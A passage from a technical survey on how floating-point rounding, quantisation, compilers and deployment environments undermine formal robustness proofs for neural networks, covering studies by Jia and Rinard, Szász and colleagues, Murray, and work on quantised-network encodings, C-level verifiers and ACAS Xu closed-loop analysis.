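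A verifier could instead get a sound lower bound by finding the order of additions that gives the lowest possible output and computing the bound in that order. But Szász and colleagues show that simple rules, such as adding from the largest number to the smallest, don't always find this order, and they suspect that finding it is NP-hard in general. The more refined kinds of bound propagation, including the one in α,β-CROWN, have the same weakness, because they reduce to interval arithmetic for a sum of constants.

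The problem becomes much easier if the deployment always uses one known order of operations, because the verifier can follow the same order. To do so, it needs details that neither the ONNX file nor the VNN-LIB query contains.

### False claims about PyTorch networks

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), Jia and Rinard made the first systematic search for such failures. They trained one network on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and another on CIFAR-10. For each network, they picked 32 test images at random from those that MIPVerify had proved robust. They tested each image with five ways of running the convolutions in PyTorch, two on a CPU and three on a GPU, for a total of 320 cases.

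Their search had three steps:

1. They dimmed the image until MIPVerify could only just prove it robust.
2. They used MIPVerify to find the permitted neighbour that came closest to being misclassified.
3. They made tiny random changes to that neighbour, staying within the permitted region, until rounding tipped the PyTorch network into a wrong answer.

This worked in 82 of the 320 cases, and at least once for every implementation on each dataset. Winograd's method, which is fast but rounds less accurately, produced 32 of the 82 successes. In the other 238 cases, either the verifier had timed out before finding a close enough neighbour or its arithmetic differed too much from PyTorch's. MIPVerify also rounds in its own calculations, so some of the 82 claims may have been false even for the real-arithmetic network.

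The dimming mattered because it left no room for error. CROWN, an incomplete verifier and forerunner of α,β-CROWN, proved 29 of the 32 original digit images robust but none of the dimmed ones. Its looser bounds acted as a safety margin, but Jia and Rinard still obtained a false claim from CROWN by choosing the network's weights themselves.

Jia and Rinard reject the remedy of proving robustness for changes of up to 0.1 and claiming it only up to 0.09999. They argue that nothing guarantees the spare 0.00001 is enough, and that the error could be much larger in some networks. They also considered an exact MILP solver, but its results would apply only to a network that also uses exact arithmetic, and they knew of no deep learning library that offered exact arithmetic. They recommended that the developers of sound verifiers state which implementations their results cover.

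### One network, several behaviours

In Jia and Rinard's experiment, each failure needed a carefully chosen image. Szász and colleagues created networks that fail on nearly every image, but only in certain environments. They altered a digit classifier so that, with the same weights and images, it labels 98.11% of the test images correctly in some environments and 0.11% in others. Two versions respond to the number format, and three respond to the order of additions. The table gives the accuracy of one of these three in eight settings. Flux is a machine-learning library for the programming language Julia.

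| Software and hardware | One image at a time | Ten images at a time |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, CPU | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| PyTorch, GPU | 0.11% | 98.11% |
| Flux, CPU | 98.11% | 0.11% |
| Flux, GPU | 0.11% | 98.11% |

A developer who tested this network with PyTorch on a GPU, ten images at a time, would find nothing wrong, but the network would misclassify almost every image on the same computer once users sent them one at a time.

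The researchers then ran ten configurations of eight verifiers on the first 100 MNIST test images. The configurations included MIPVerify and three versions of β-CROWN, a component of α,β-CROWN. Since the altered networks can misclassify these images in some environment, a practically sound verifier should not prove them robust on any of these images, and a configuration passed a test if it met this standard.

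| What the network responds to | Settings in which it misbehaved | Configurations that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Number format | the format chosen in advance | 0 of 10 |
| Order of additions, easiest test | 5 of 8 | 10 of 10 |
| Order of additions, middle test | 1 of 8 | 4 of 10 |
| Order of additions, hardest test | 0 of 8 | 0 of 10 |

The number-format test reflects a common situation, since the most widely used libraries run networks in 32 bits by default, while nine of the ten configurations computed in 64 bits. Each of those nine missed a network that misbehaves in 32 bits. The tenth computed in 32 bits and missed one that misbehaves in 64.

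All ten tools passed the easiest ordering test because bounds computed in the usual left-to-right order happen to include the bad output. Szász and colleagues say four tools passed the middle test by luck, since those tools compute wider ranges or may add in a different order.

The hardest test is more debatable because the network behaved normally in all eight settings. It misbehaves only under an order of additions that is possible but that none of the tested machines used. Szász and colleagues argue that a verifier should still cover this order, because it is very difficult to list the orders a complex system might use. Someone who controls the machine and has fixed the order could reasonably accept a verifier that covers only that order.

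These networks were built to deceive, so the results do not show how often ordinary networks have the same problem. The results matter most to someone who receives a network from an untrusted source and relies on a verifier to decide whether to accept it.

### How much this matters for ordinary networks

The best evidence for networks that nobody has tampered with comes from Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*. Murray examined the verified Dafny certifier he had developed with Tobler and Syeda. The certifier computes with exact fractions, so its own rounding can't cause a false certificate. It also overestimates the network's sensitivity, and Murray wanted to know whether this overestimate was large enough to cover the network's rounding errors.

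A proof isn't always enough to guarantee that the deployed network is robust. Murray searched for pairs of nearly identical inputs that a network classifies differently, even though the certifier declares the first robust within a distance that includes the second. He tried three networks, which classify digits, items of clothing and CIFAR-10 images, and stopped after finding 30 pairs for each. In 32-bit arithmetic, the certified distances (radii) were between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. A practical certificate for the digits would use a Euclidean radius of 0.3.

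Ordinary image files store each pixel as one of 256 levels, so the smallest possible change to a pixel is 1/255, or about 0.004. That is roughly 2,000 times the largest of these 32-bit radii, so two different image files can never be close enough to form such a pair. In 64-bit arithmetic, the radii shrink to between 10⁻¹⁶ and 5 × 10⁻¹⁵. In 16-bit arithmetic, they grow to between 0.0004 and 0.009. The upper end is larger than a one-level change to a pixel, so two different image files could be close enough to form such a pair.

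Murray's second search tested something closer to what a user would want to know. For every test image that the certifier declared robust at the standard radius, he looked for another ordinary image within that radius that the 32-bit network classified differently. He found none for any of the three networks. The search could have missed some, since it followed the network's gradient from several starting points and didn't try every image. Still, the result is consistent with the errors being tiny compared with the margin by which most images passed.

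Murray then repeated the search on a digit-classifying network with weights chosen by an adversary. The altered network had almost the same accuracy as the original (98.33% compared with 98.40%), and the certifier certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images as robust at radius 0.3. For 24 of them, he found an ordinary image within that radius that the network classified differently. After similar changes to the clothing and CIFAR-10 networks, he found 204 false certificates for clothing (2.5% of those issued) and 370 for CIFAR-10 (7.9%). The true numbers may be higher, because this search was also incomplete.

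The certifier can't distinguish the normal networks from the altered ones because both have the same sensitivity in real arithmetic and nearly the same margins. They differ only in their rounding errors, which the certifier never checks. The 32-bit certificates for the normal networks held because those errors were small. To rely on the errors being small, a user needs a separate bound on them, and Murray goes on to develop a certifier that computes one.

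Murray's experiments also assume that the machine follows the standard rules for floating-point arithmetic, which some popular software does not. He tested the machine-learning library TensorFlow by running single additions and multiplications through it and comparing the results with correctly rounded ones. In 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic, TensorFlow replaced extremely small results with zero (in 32 bits, anything below about 10⁻³⁸). He found no supported way to turn this off, so he ran his networks with other software. Specialised hardware and software that fuses operations into one step can also depart from these rules, but he leaves both for future work.

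Whether rounding changes a decision depends on how close the decision was. *Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment* (2026) notes that, for medical images, a small numerical difference is harmless if the leading answer is well ahead. In *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (2026), one language model received the same question about the 1966 World Cup on three systems. Its scores differed on all three, but its predicted next word changed on only one.

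For a verified property, the user can measure some of this slack by checking a stricter version. In the worked example, the query y ≥ 2.1 is also UNSAT, so the property y < 2.5 could fail only if rounding raised the output by more than 0.4. An error that large is very unlikely in a network with two neurons and small weights. For a deep network from an unknown source, however, the slack is useful only alongside a proved limit on the rounding error.

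### Changes made after verification

Engineers often change a network between verifying and deploying it. The most common large change is quantisation, which replaces the weights, and sometimes the values passed between layers, with numbers that have far fewer bits, so the network needs less memory and computation. *Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking* (2021) gives a small example in which the output must be at least 2.7. At one input, the original network outputs 2.745, but with only six binary digits after the point, the output falls to about 2.687 and violates the property.

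The difference here is about 0.06, many thousands of times larger than a typical 32-bit rounding error on a number of this size. A proof for the original network therefore establishes little about the quantised one unless something connects the two. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (2020) makes the same point and concludes that quantised networks need their own verification methods.

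One way to connect the original network to its quantised version is to prove a limit on how far their outputs can differ. *QEBVerif* (2022) presents a tool that does this for every input in a region, first with quick bounds and then, if those are too loose, with a MILP solver. Suppose the tool proved that quantising the network in the worked example changes y by at most 0.3. Since y never exceeds 2 in the original, it could never exceed 2.3 in the quantised version, so the property y < 2.5 would still hold. A limit of 0.6 would only guarantee that y stays at or below 2.6, which is not enough to show whether the property holds.

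Quantisation can also stop the order of additions from affecting the result, because integer addition gives the same total in any order unless the total overflows. This applies only if the machine adds integers. Some quantised networks store their weights as integers to save memory but convert them back to floating-point numbers before computing, so the order of additions still matters.

Compilers and other optimising software make subtler changes. For example, they may merge a layer that multiplies by 3 into the previous layer's weights. This changes nothing in real arithmetic, but in 64-bit arithmetic a weight of 0.1 becomes 0.30000000000000004, so the merged network has slightly different weights from the verified one. *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (2025) found that current deep learning compilers preserve a model's observable decisions but not its exact computation.

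The safest approach is to test the deployed network itself, after all these changes. Testing every input is usually impossible, but *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (2021) does so for networks with few inputs by rounding the inputs to a grid and running the deployed implementation on every grid point.

Even then, the weights can change while the network is in use. An 8-bit weight of 85 becomes −43 if its first bit flips, because that bit counts for −128. In a 32-bit floating-point weight, one flipped bit can turn 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸. An attacker can cause such errors with Rowhammer, a technique of reading nearby rows of a memory chip so often that electrical charge leaks between them. Checking a fingerprint of the network file, like the one Vehicle stores, doesn't detect these errors, because the file on disk is intact.

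*Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) extends the proof to cover these errors. Its tool, BFAVerifier, treats each vulnerable weight as an unknown that could take any value a permitted bit flip would produce. It tries to prove that the property holds for all those values, using a MILP solver if its faster bounds fail. Zhang and colleagues tested it on quantised MNIST and ACAS Xu networks with 30 to 5,120 hidden neurons, against attacks that flip up to four bits, by default in a single weight or bias. For most of the networks, they proved that these attacks could not succeed. The proofs don't cover an attacker who can write to the memory directly.

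## Encoding the arithmetic the machine performs

Suppose a network has a single weight, y = 0.3x, and the property to verify is that y is at least 2.8 for every x from 10 to 12. In real arithmetic, the smallest output is 3.0, at x = 10, so the property holds. If the machine stores every number as a multiple of 0.25, it rounds the weight to 0.25. The output at x = 10 is then 2.5, so the property fails.

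A solver can find this failure if the query describes what the machine does. The machine stores each number as a whole number of quarters, so 0.3 becomes 1 and 10 becomes 40. Their product is 40, which now counts sixteenths. To get back to quarters, the machine divides by 4 and drops the remainder, which leaves 10 quarters, or 2.5. The query is:

- X is a whole number from 40 to 48
- Y = (1 × X) / 4, rounded down
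- Y < 11.2, because 2.8 is 11.2 quarters

The solver returns SAT with X = 40.

Many quantised networks use fixed-point arithmetic. Each layer sums products of integers, divides by a power of two, rounds down, and clips the result to the range its bits can hold. Encodings for real-arithmetic networks leave out the rounding and clipping, so fixed-point networks need their own encodings.

### Numbers as strings of bits

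SMT solvers have a theory of bit vectors, in which a variable is a string of bits and the operations work as they do in a processor. Rounding is easy in this theory. Dividing by 4 and rounding down means dropping the last two bits, so 41 (101001 in binary) becomes 10 (1010).

Multiplication and addition take the most computation. The solver usually has to turn them into circuits, with a true-or-false variable for each bit and several clauses for each gate, and pass the result to a Boolean solver. Adding two bits takes seven clauses, four for the sum and three for the carry. A layer with 784 inputs and 64 neurons has 50,176 multiplications.

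Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner encoded whole quantised networks this way in 2020. Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2021), in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks*, then made the formulas smaller in three ways:

- They used interval arithmetic to find neurons that can't reach zero or can't reach their upper limit, and removed the cases that never occur.
- They gave each variable only the bits it needs. A sum of 784 products of 6-bit numbers could need 23 bits, but 10 are enough if the intervals show that it stays between −500 and 500.
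- They reused multiplications. Once the formula contains 3x, for example, it can get 6x by shifting the bits one place.

The robustness tests used a 6-bit digit classifier with 52,650 parameters. The table shows the share of queries that each encoding settled. For the 2020 version, it gives the result from the faster of two Boolean solvers.

| Permitted change to each integer input | 2020 encoding | 2021 encoding |
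|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.9% | 100% |
| 2 | 20.2% | 94.9% |
| 3 | 2.1% | 74.0% |
| 4 | 1.0% | 55.7% |

The median time for a settled query fell from 2,798 seconds to 5. Nearly all of the improvement came from the intervals. Without the simplified activation functions, the new encoding settled 88 of the 391 queries instead of 318, while leaving out either of the other two changes reduced the number settled by at most three. Tight bounds matter as much here as for real-arithmetic networks.

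### A hardness result about very long numbers

Henzinger and colleagues also proved that verifying integer networks is PSPACE-hard if the output condition may combine whole bit strings with "and", "or" and "not". By comparison, the real-arithmetic problem with linear constraints is NP-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. It contains all of NP and is thought to contain much harder problems too.

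Their proof translates logical statements that mix "for every" with "there is", such as "for every p there is a q that differs from p", where p and q are each true or false. For this statement, one output of the network is the constant string 01, which lists both values of p. Another output copies the network's input, a two-bit string that gives a choice of q for each value of p. The output condition requires the two strings to differ in every position. The input 10 satisfies this condition, so the statement is true.

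The construction checks every case at once by packing them into one long number. With k variables after "for every", each number needs 2ᵏ bits, so 40 variables need about a trillion bits. The query stays short only because it specifies the length of the numbers without writing them out.

No real network uses numbers like that. In an 8-bit network, a counterexample is a short list of bits that anyone can check quickly by running the network, so the problem is in NP. Henzinger and colleagues suggest that the theorem partly explains why tools for quantised networks lagged behind, but it can't explain the lag for 8-bit networks, where slow encodings are a more likely cause. They acknowledge that their output conditions are more expressive than the linear inequalities most people use.

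### Rounding down with linear constraints

MILP solvers have whole-number variables but no operation for rounding. In 2022, Mistry, Saha and Biswas, in *An MILP Encoding for Efficient Verification of Quantized Deep Neural Networks*, showed that two inequalities are enough. Suppose the input in the first example is 10.25, stored as 41. Dividing by 4 gives 10.25 quarters, and the machine rounds this down to 10. The encoding introduces a whole number n and requires

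10.25 − 0.75 ≤ n ≤ 10.25

The only whole number between 9.5 and 10.25 is 10. The constant 0.75 works for every input because division by 4 leaves a fraction of 0, 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. Subtracting 0.75 therefore gives a lower bound that includes the rounded-down value but excludes the whole number below it. For division by 2ᶠ, the constant can be anything from 1 − 2⁻ᶠ up to, but not including, 1.

The clipping takes a minimum and a maximum, which a MILP can encode with 0/1 variables, much as it encodes the ReLU. Some processors instead wrap around when a number gets too large, so that 127 + 1 becomes −128. Wraparound is easy to express with bit vectors but awkward in a MILP, and Mistry and colleagues leave it out. A proof from their tool therefore doesn't cover a chip that wraps around, unless no value overflows.

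Such details are easy to get wrong. The formula in their paper correctly gives 8-bit numbers a range of −128 to 127, but the worked examples clip at −256 and 255, a range that requires nine bits. A verifier that used the wider range would leave a value of 200 unchanged, whereas the chip would clip it to 127.

The solver's own rounding is another difficulty, since Gurobi calculates in floating point even when the network uses only integers. Mistry and colleagues recommend a single constant for the whole network, 1 − 2⁻²ᴮ for B-bit numbers. This is about 0.000015 below 1 with 8 bits, but only about 0.0000000002 below 1 with 16 bits, which is far smaller than Gurobi's default tolerance of 0.000001. With 16 bits, the solver could therefore accept 9 where the machine computes exactly 10. This could cause false counterexamples, which replay would expose. Choosing a constant for each division would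 avoid the problem.

The table compares the MILP encoding with an earlier bit-vector encoding on 8-bit networks. The time limit was 60 seconds for the smallest digit network and an hour for the rest.

| Network | Queries | MILP, one thread | MILP, eight threads | Bit vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 2 hidden layers of 16 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Digits, 10 hidden layers of 10 | 100 | 86 | 100 | 0 |
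| Digits, 2 hidden layers of 256 | 100 | 92 | 100 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 180 | 140 | 160 | 175 |

The MILP encoding won easily on the digits but lost on ACAS Xu. Mistry and colleagues suspect that Gurobi got stuck in an unpromising part of the search, since running eight differently configured searches at once halved the number of timeouts.

They also compared their tool with the improved 2021 encoding. Their tool settled all 800 queries about digits and clothing, and they report 288 timeouts for the 2021 encoding, which seems too high. The figure equals 800 minus the 512 queries that Henzinger and colleagues reported as settled, but the 2021 experiments covered only 655 queries, so at most 143 went unsettled. Median times were similar for both encodings, at 4 to 6 seconds, and the MILP's advantage was on the hard queries.

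These experiments are several years old, and their largest network had about 270,000 weights. Later tools for integer networks often compute fast bounds first and fall back on an exact MILP, as the 2025 bit-flip verifier by Zhang and colleagues does.

### Networks with one-bit weights

Binarised networks are the extreme case of quantisation. Every weight and hidden value is +1 or −1, and a neuron outputs +1 if its sum is positive. A neuron with weights +1, +1 and −1 can be described with three Boolean variables: a is true when the first input is +1, b when the second is +1, and c when the third is −1. When a variable is true, its input matches the weight and adds 1 to the sum. The sum is positive exactly when at least two of the variables are true.

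Six clauses express this. Three make the output +1 if any two of a, b and c are true, and the other three make it −1 if any two are false. The formula contains no numbers, so rounding and the order of additions can't affect the result. For neurons with hundreds of inputs, listing every combination would take far too many clauses, so encodings use extra variables to build a counter.

In 2018, Narodytska and others proposed verifying one-bit networks with a Boolean solver. Henzinger and colleagues say this approach can handle networks of a decent size but point out that few people use one-bit networks in practice.

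Integer programming is an alternative. With 1 for true and 0 for false, and an output y of 1 for +1 and 0 for −1, the same neuron becomes

2y ≤ a + b + c ≤ 1 + 2y

This encoding is exact for whole numbers, but its relaxation is loose. When a and b are 1 and c is 0, the true output is 1, yet the relaxation also allows y = 0.5. Adding the inequality y ≥ a + b − 1 rules out that value. *On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem* (2025) describes earlier work on finding such inequalities, for single neurons in 2021 and for pairs of neurons in the same layer in 2024. The paper's method works forward from the first layer and is strongest at proving robustness. An earlier layer-by-layer method could find successful attacks but could not prove that none existed.

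### Verifying the C code

Most networks use floating-point numbers, which are spaced farther apart at larger magnitudes. To add two of them, a processor lines up their binary points, adds, rescales the result and rounds it, so the circuit for each addition is much larger than one for integers. The order of the additions can also change the result, and an ONNX file doesn't specify it.

One solution is to convert the network to C and verify that program instead of the ONNX file. The C code specifies the number format and the order of operations, and general software verifiers can check the property as an assertion in the code.

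Encoding the machine's arithmetic catches errors that verifiers using real arithmetic cannot detect. For example, the activation function SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|), never decreases as x increases in real arithmetic, but in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at x = 15.00000286.

*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) tests eight software verifiers on 912 C programs, ranging from single mathematical functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. The property being checked holds for 450 of the programs and fails for 462, so a tool that always gave the same answer would be right only about half the time.

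They established the right answers for functions and networks with a single input by running the code on every relevant 32-bit number. They built other programs so that the answer was known in advance, for example by encoding logic puzzles. They also translated networks from VNN-COMP into C and replayed the known counterexamples. For 125 of these translated programs, though, the expected answer of "safe" comes only from verifiers that use real arithmetic, and rounding could have made some of those answers wrong.

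Each verifier had 15 minutes of processor time per program.

| Verifier | Correct answers | False counterexamples | False proofs | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 121 | 0 | 420 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 0 | 750 |
| Pinaka | 115 | 82 | 0 | 715 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 0 | 10 | 853 |
| CPAChecker | 37 | 0 | 0 | 875 |
| UAutomizer | 36 | 12 | 0 | 864 |
| 2LS | 14 | 0 | 0 | 898 |
| DIVINE | 9 | 0 | 0 | 903 |

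On average, the tools answered 11% of the queries correctly and 3% incorrectly. CBMC's score is less impressive than it looks, because 305 of its correct answers were counterexamples and more than a quarter of all its counterexamples were false. PeSCo produced ten false proofs, all for networks that encode logic puzzles. These are more dangerous than false counterexamples because replay can't expose them.

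Some of the false counterexamples came from missing library code. The exact results of functions such as exp and tanh depend on which version of C's mathematical library the machine uses. When Manino and colleagues supplied the source code of one version, almost all the wrong answers from CBMC and Pinaka on programs that call these functions disappeared. CPAChecker and PeSCo did worse with the same code, answering more queries but getting most of them wrong.

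Size is the main obstacle. ESBMC, the most successful of the tools that gave no wrong answers, settled all the logic puzzles with five variables, four of those with eight, and none of the larger ones. In VNN-COMP, four real-arithmetic verifiers settled puzzles with up to 100 variables, although these were different puzzles. ESBMC also settled only 6 of 96 queries about networks with a single input. Manino and colleagues had already found the answers to those queries by trying every possible input.

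The tools in the table date from the 2024 software verification competition, and progress since then has been uneven. The 2025 version of ESBMC raised its correct answers from 162 to 231 but gave ten wrong ones. The 2026 version gave no wrong answers but only 114 correct ones. The benchmark has also exposed serious bugs. An earlier edition revealed one in ESBMC that had gone unnoticed since 2022, and fixing it removed 295 wrong answers. Manino and colleagues all work on ESBMC, but they ran it unmodified for the comparison.

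Even a correct proof about C code assumes that the compiler preserves the arithmetic. Some compilers, for example, fuse a multiplication and an addition into one operation that rounds once instead of twice.

### Leaving room for rounding

A verifier can calculate how large the rounding errors could be and prove the property with that much to spare, instead of reproducing every rounding step. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic that rounds to the nearest number, each addition or multiplication is off by at most one part in 2²⁴, unless the result is extremely small or large.

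This is enough to settle the query for the deployed version of the worked network, y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). Neither sum exceeds 2 in absolute value, so rounding changes each by at most 0.00000012. The ReLUs don't enlarge those errors, and the last addition contributes about 0.00000012 more. The deployed y is therefore within 0.0000004 of the true value, which never exceeds 2, so y < 2.5 on any machine that follows the rounding rule with at least 32 bits.

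FMIPVerify, a verifier published in 2024, builds this allowance into its constraints. Where an ordinary MILP encoding has an equation such as s = a + b, this kind of encoding lets s lie anywhere in a narrow interval around a + b. If the loosened problem has no solution, the property holds however the machine rounds within those intervals. The intervals make the problem harder to solve. Murray notes that FMIPVerify was tested on images of digits and clothing shrunk to 7 × 7 pixels (49 inputs instead of the usual 784), with networks about a tenth the size of his.

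Murray keeps rounding out of the solver altogether. His certifier builds on the verified Dafny one, which compares the top score's lead with the network's sensitivity times the radius. The new version subtracts two more amounts from the lead:

lead − sensitivity × radius − error at the image − error nearby > 0

Suppose the top score leads by 1.0, the lead can change by at most 2 for each unit of distance, and the radius is 0.3. In real arithmetic, the lead can then shrink by up to 0.6, which leaves at least 0.4. If the arithmetic error in each of the two scores is at most 0.01, the certifier accepts the image with 0.38 to spare. If someone has altered the weights so that each error could reach 0.25, the certifier rejects the image because the errors could total 0.5, which is more than the remaining lead.

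The argument needs two error terms because the sensitivity bound is valid only in real arithmetic, where a small change in the input causes a proportionally small change in the output. With rounding, the output can jump by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. The argument therefore goes from the machine's scores for the image to the true scores, then to the true scores for a neighbouring image, and finally to the machine's scores for that neighbour. The first and last steps each add an error term.

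The certifier bounds the error layer by layer. The error after a layer is at most the previous error, multiplied by the most the layer can amplify it, plus the layer's own rounding error. For a neuron that adds n products, that rounding error is at most (1 + u)ⁿ − 1 times the sum of the products' absolute values. In 32-bit arithmetic u is 2⁻²⁴, so with 784 inputs the rounding error is at most 0.005% of that sum. In 16-bit arithmetic u is 2⁻¹¹ and the bound rises to 47%, which is too loose to be useful.

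This bound holds for every order of additions, so it can be used without knowing which order the machine uses, and it avoids the problem Szász and colleagues found with interval bounds.

Worst-case rounding errors can be far larger than the actual ones, so before deployment the certifier can also run the network on the image in 64-bit arithmetic and measure how far the 32-bit values differ from the 64-bit ones. The 64-bit run has its own tiny rounding error, and the certifier adds a proven bound for it. The certifier also uses the measured sizes of the neurons' values to tighten the error term for neighbouring images.

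### What 32-bit certificates cost

Murray compared his certifier with GPUPoly, part of the ERAN verifier from ETH Zürich. GPUPoly uses bound propagation and widens its bounds to allow for the network's rounding. For each network and tool, the table gives the percentage of test images that the network classified correctly and the tool certified, first in real arithmetic and then for 32-bit execution. "Kept" is the 32-bit figure as a share of the real-arithmetic one.

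| Images | Murray: real | 32-bit | Kept | GPUPoly: real | 32-bit | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 95.40 | 95.31 | 99.9% | 97.09 | 96.73 | 99.6% |
| Clothing | 79.54 | 79.08 | 99.4% | 49.43 | 17.49 | 35.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95 | 27.52 | 76.6% | 41.26 | 3.00 | 7.3% |
| Characters, 62 classes | 75.37 | 75.01 | 99.5% | 74.46 | 52.13 | 70.0% |
| Characters, 47 classes | 71.25 | 70.06 | 98.3% | 54.54 | 0.69 | 1.3% |

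GPUPoly loses so many certificates because it adds an allowance for every multiplication, and these allowances grow as they pass through wide and deep networks. Neither tool lost any certificates in 64-bit arithmetic, and neither could certify anything in 16-bit arithmetic.

The comparison favours GPUPoly in two ways. Its standard 32-bit mode certified 90.46% of the digits but at most 0.02% of the images for each of the other networks, so Murray modified it to account for only part of the rounding. The modified version isn't sound for 32-bit networks, and a sound version would certify fewer images. GPUPoly also had to cover a smaller set of changes to each image.

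However, the choice of networks favours Murray's method. All of them were trained in a way that keeps sensitivity low. Without such training, his method often can't certify deep networks even before accounting for rounding. The results show that accounting for 32-bit rounding can add little overhead, but only for networks trained with this kind of certificate in mind.

The loss is largest on CIFAR-10, where the certifier would have kept only 47% of its certificates without the 64-bit measurements. The classifier for 62 characters has the same hidden layers and lost very little, so the size of the network does not explain the difference. Rounding errors grow with the size of the input, while the lead an image needs in real arithmetic grows with the radius. Relative to the radius, CIFAR-10 inputs are about six times as large as the character images.

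The certifier is also faster, taking 2 to 16 milliseconds per image on a laptop, compared with 92 to 547 milliseconds for the modified GPUPoly on a data-centre GPU. The certifier must first bound how much each layer can amplify its input, which takes between a few seconds and a few minutes per network. The older exact method took tens of hours for the first CIFAR-10 layer alone.

The new certifier rejected every false certificate that the older one had issued, including those for deliberately altered networks. It certified no images for the altered networks at the usual radii, so a user would at least know that something was wrong.

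### What Murray's certificates assume

Murray proved his results in Rocq, a proof assistant, starting from a short list of standard facts about matrices. The theorems apply to machines that meet several conditions:

- **Rounding.** Every operation rounds to the nearest representable number. Other rounding modes need error limits twice as large, and the Rocq proof doesn't cover them.
- **Very small numbers.** The machine keeps them instead of replacing them with zero, as TensorFlow does in 32-bit arithmetic. Murray gives larger error limits for machines that do this, again without a Rocq proof.
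- **Order of additions.** The error limit holds for any order on paper, but the Rocq proof covers only one, from the first product to the last.
- **Separate operations.** Fused operations, specialised hardware routines and low-precision accelerators are left for future work.
- **Activation functions.** They must not round. ReLU qualifies, but sigmoid and tanh don't.

The Rocq proof does not cover the program that issues the certificates, which is about 2,000 lines of Python. Murray wrote both with the help of AI tools. Rocq checks every step of the proof, but nothing comparable checks the Python. The program's real-arithmetic part reproduces the results of the verified Dafny certifier on three networks. For the part that handles rounding, which is the new contribution, users have to rely on Murray's audit and tests.

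## Deciding what a verified property supports

If a supplier delivers a network, a query and a solver log that ends in UNSAT, the log directly supports only the conclusion that the solver found no solution to the constraints it built. Any stronger conclusion rests on further assumptions, and each needs its own evidence.

| Assumption | Evidence that would settle it | What usually comes with the result |
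|---|---|---|
| Property: the query states the requirement | The requirement in its original units, an independent review of the query, a test that the input region isn't empty | A VNN-LIB file |
| Encoding: the constraints describe the network file | A precise definition of every operator, and outputs from the encoding that match outputs from the file | An ONNX file |
| Bounds: each neuron's computed range contains all its real values | A proof of every range that starts from the input region alone | Nothing separate |
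| Solver: it discarded no case that has a solution | A proof certificate | The word UNSAT, sometimes from several solvers |
| Checker: it accepts only valid certificates | Exact arithmetic and a proof that the checker is correct | No checker, or one that rounds |
| Arithmetic: rounding doesn't break the property | A proved limit on the rounding error that is smaller than the property's margin, or an encoding of the machine's own arithmetic | A proof about real numbers |
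| Environment: the deployed software and hardware behave as the arithmetic proof assumes | A record of the chip, libraries, compiler settings and batch size, with tests on the target machine | At most a fingerprint of the network file |
| Surrounding system: the property is enough to keep the whole system safe | A proof or tests that include sensors, physical motion, people and repeated decisions | Nothing |

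Cordeiro and colleagues compared eight tools on five features, including precise semantics, proof certificates and support for the deployed implementation, and none had all five.

If the possible inputs are few enough, running the deployed program on all of them covers several rows at once. The result doesn't depend on the encoding, the bounds, the solver or the checker, and it includes the effects of the machine's rounding.

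Strong evidence in the other rows can't make up for missing evidence in the last one. Suppose a cruise-control network is correctly proved to brake at 3 metres per second squared whenever the gap to the car in front is below 20 metres. A car closing that gap at 15 metres per second needs 37.5 metres to lose that speed. If it starts braking at 20 metres, it will crash even though the network satisfies the property.

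### ACAS Xu, row by row

The verification results for the ACAS Xu networks are well supported, since several verifiers settle every competition query and Marabou has produced certificates for many of the UNSAT answers. The evidence is weaker for arithmetic and the execution environment, because the standard proofs use real numbers and don't cover a specific chip or library. The networks also come from an early prototype, so the proofs don't apply to later versions of the system.

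The largest gap is that a verified property covers the network but not the system around it. In the property about an intruder straight ahead, the two aircraft are less than a second from meeting. The strongest advisory turns the aircraft by 3 degrees per second, which moves it only about 22 feet sideways in that time. The small differences in angle that the input region allows add at most about 150 feet. A near mid-air collision, which the system exists to prevent, means passing within 500 feet horizontally with no vertical separation. If the aircraft are at the same altitude, every encounter in the region therefore ends in a near mid-air collision, whatever the network advises.

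The property is still a reasonable sanity check, since "clear of conflict" would be an absurd advisory at that moment. But whether the aircraft avoid each other depends on the advisories of the previous half-minute, and the query contains only one advisory.

### Verifying the loop

Closed-loop verification checks the network together with the machine it controls. The network's output changes the machine's motion, which changes the next input, and the property concerns the whole sequence.

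Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, did this for ACAS Xu by working backwards from the collision:

1. They divided all near-collision states into small cells by position, speed and heading.
2. For each cell, they computed exactly where the aircraft could have been one second earlier, given the advisory in force.
3. They ran the networks on a grid of points covering those earlier states, and discarded the points where the networks would have given a different advisory.
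4. They repeated this until no states remained, or until they reached a state with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart, which is outside the system's operating range.

If the search runs out of earlier states for every cell, no flight that starts outside the operating range ends in a near collision. If it reaches a valid starting state, it has found a possible collision path. The networks receive inputs rounded to the grid, so a proof applies to a system that rounds its inputs in the same way. Bak and Tran made the grid finer until they found starting states from which the original system, without rounding, also collided.

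The analysis assumed perfect sensors, an aircraft that followed each advisory instantly, and an intruder that flew straight at constant speed. These assumptions favoured the networks, so a proof of safety is weaker evidence that the system is safe in harder conditions, while a counterexample is stronger evidence that it isn't, because the system failed even in ideal ones.

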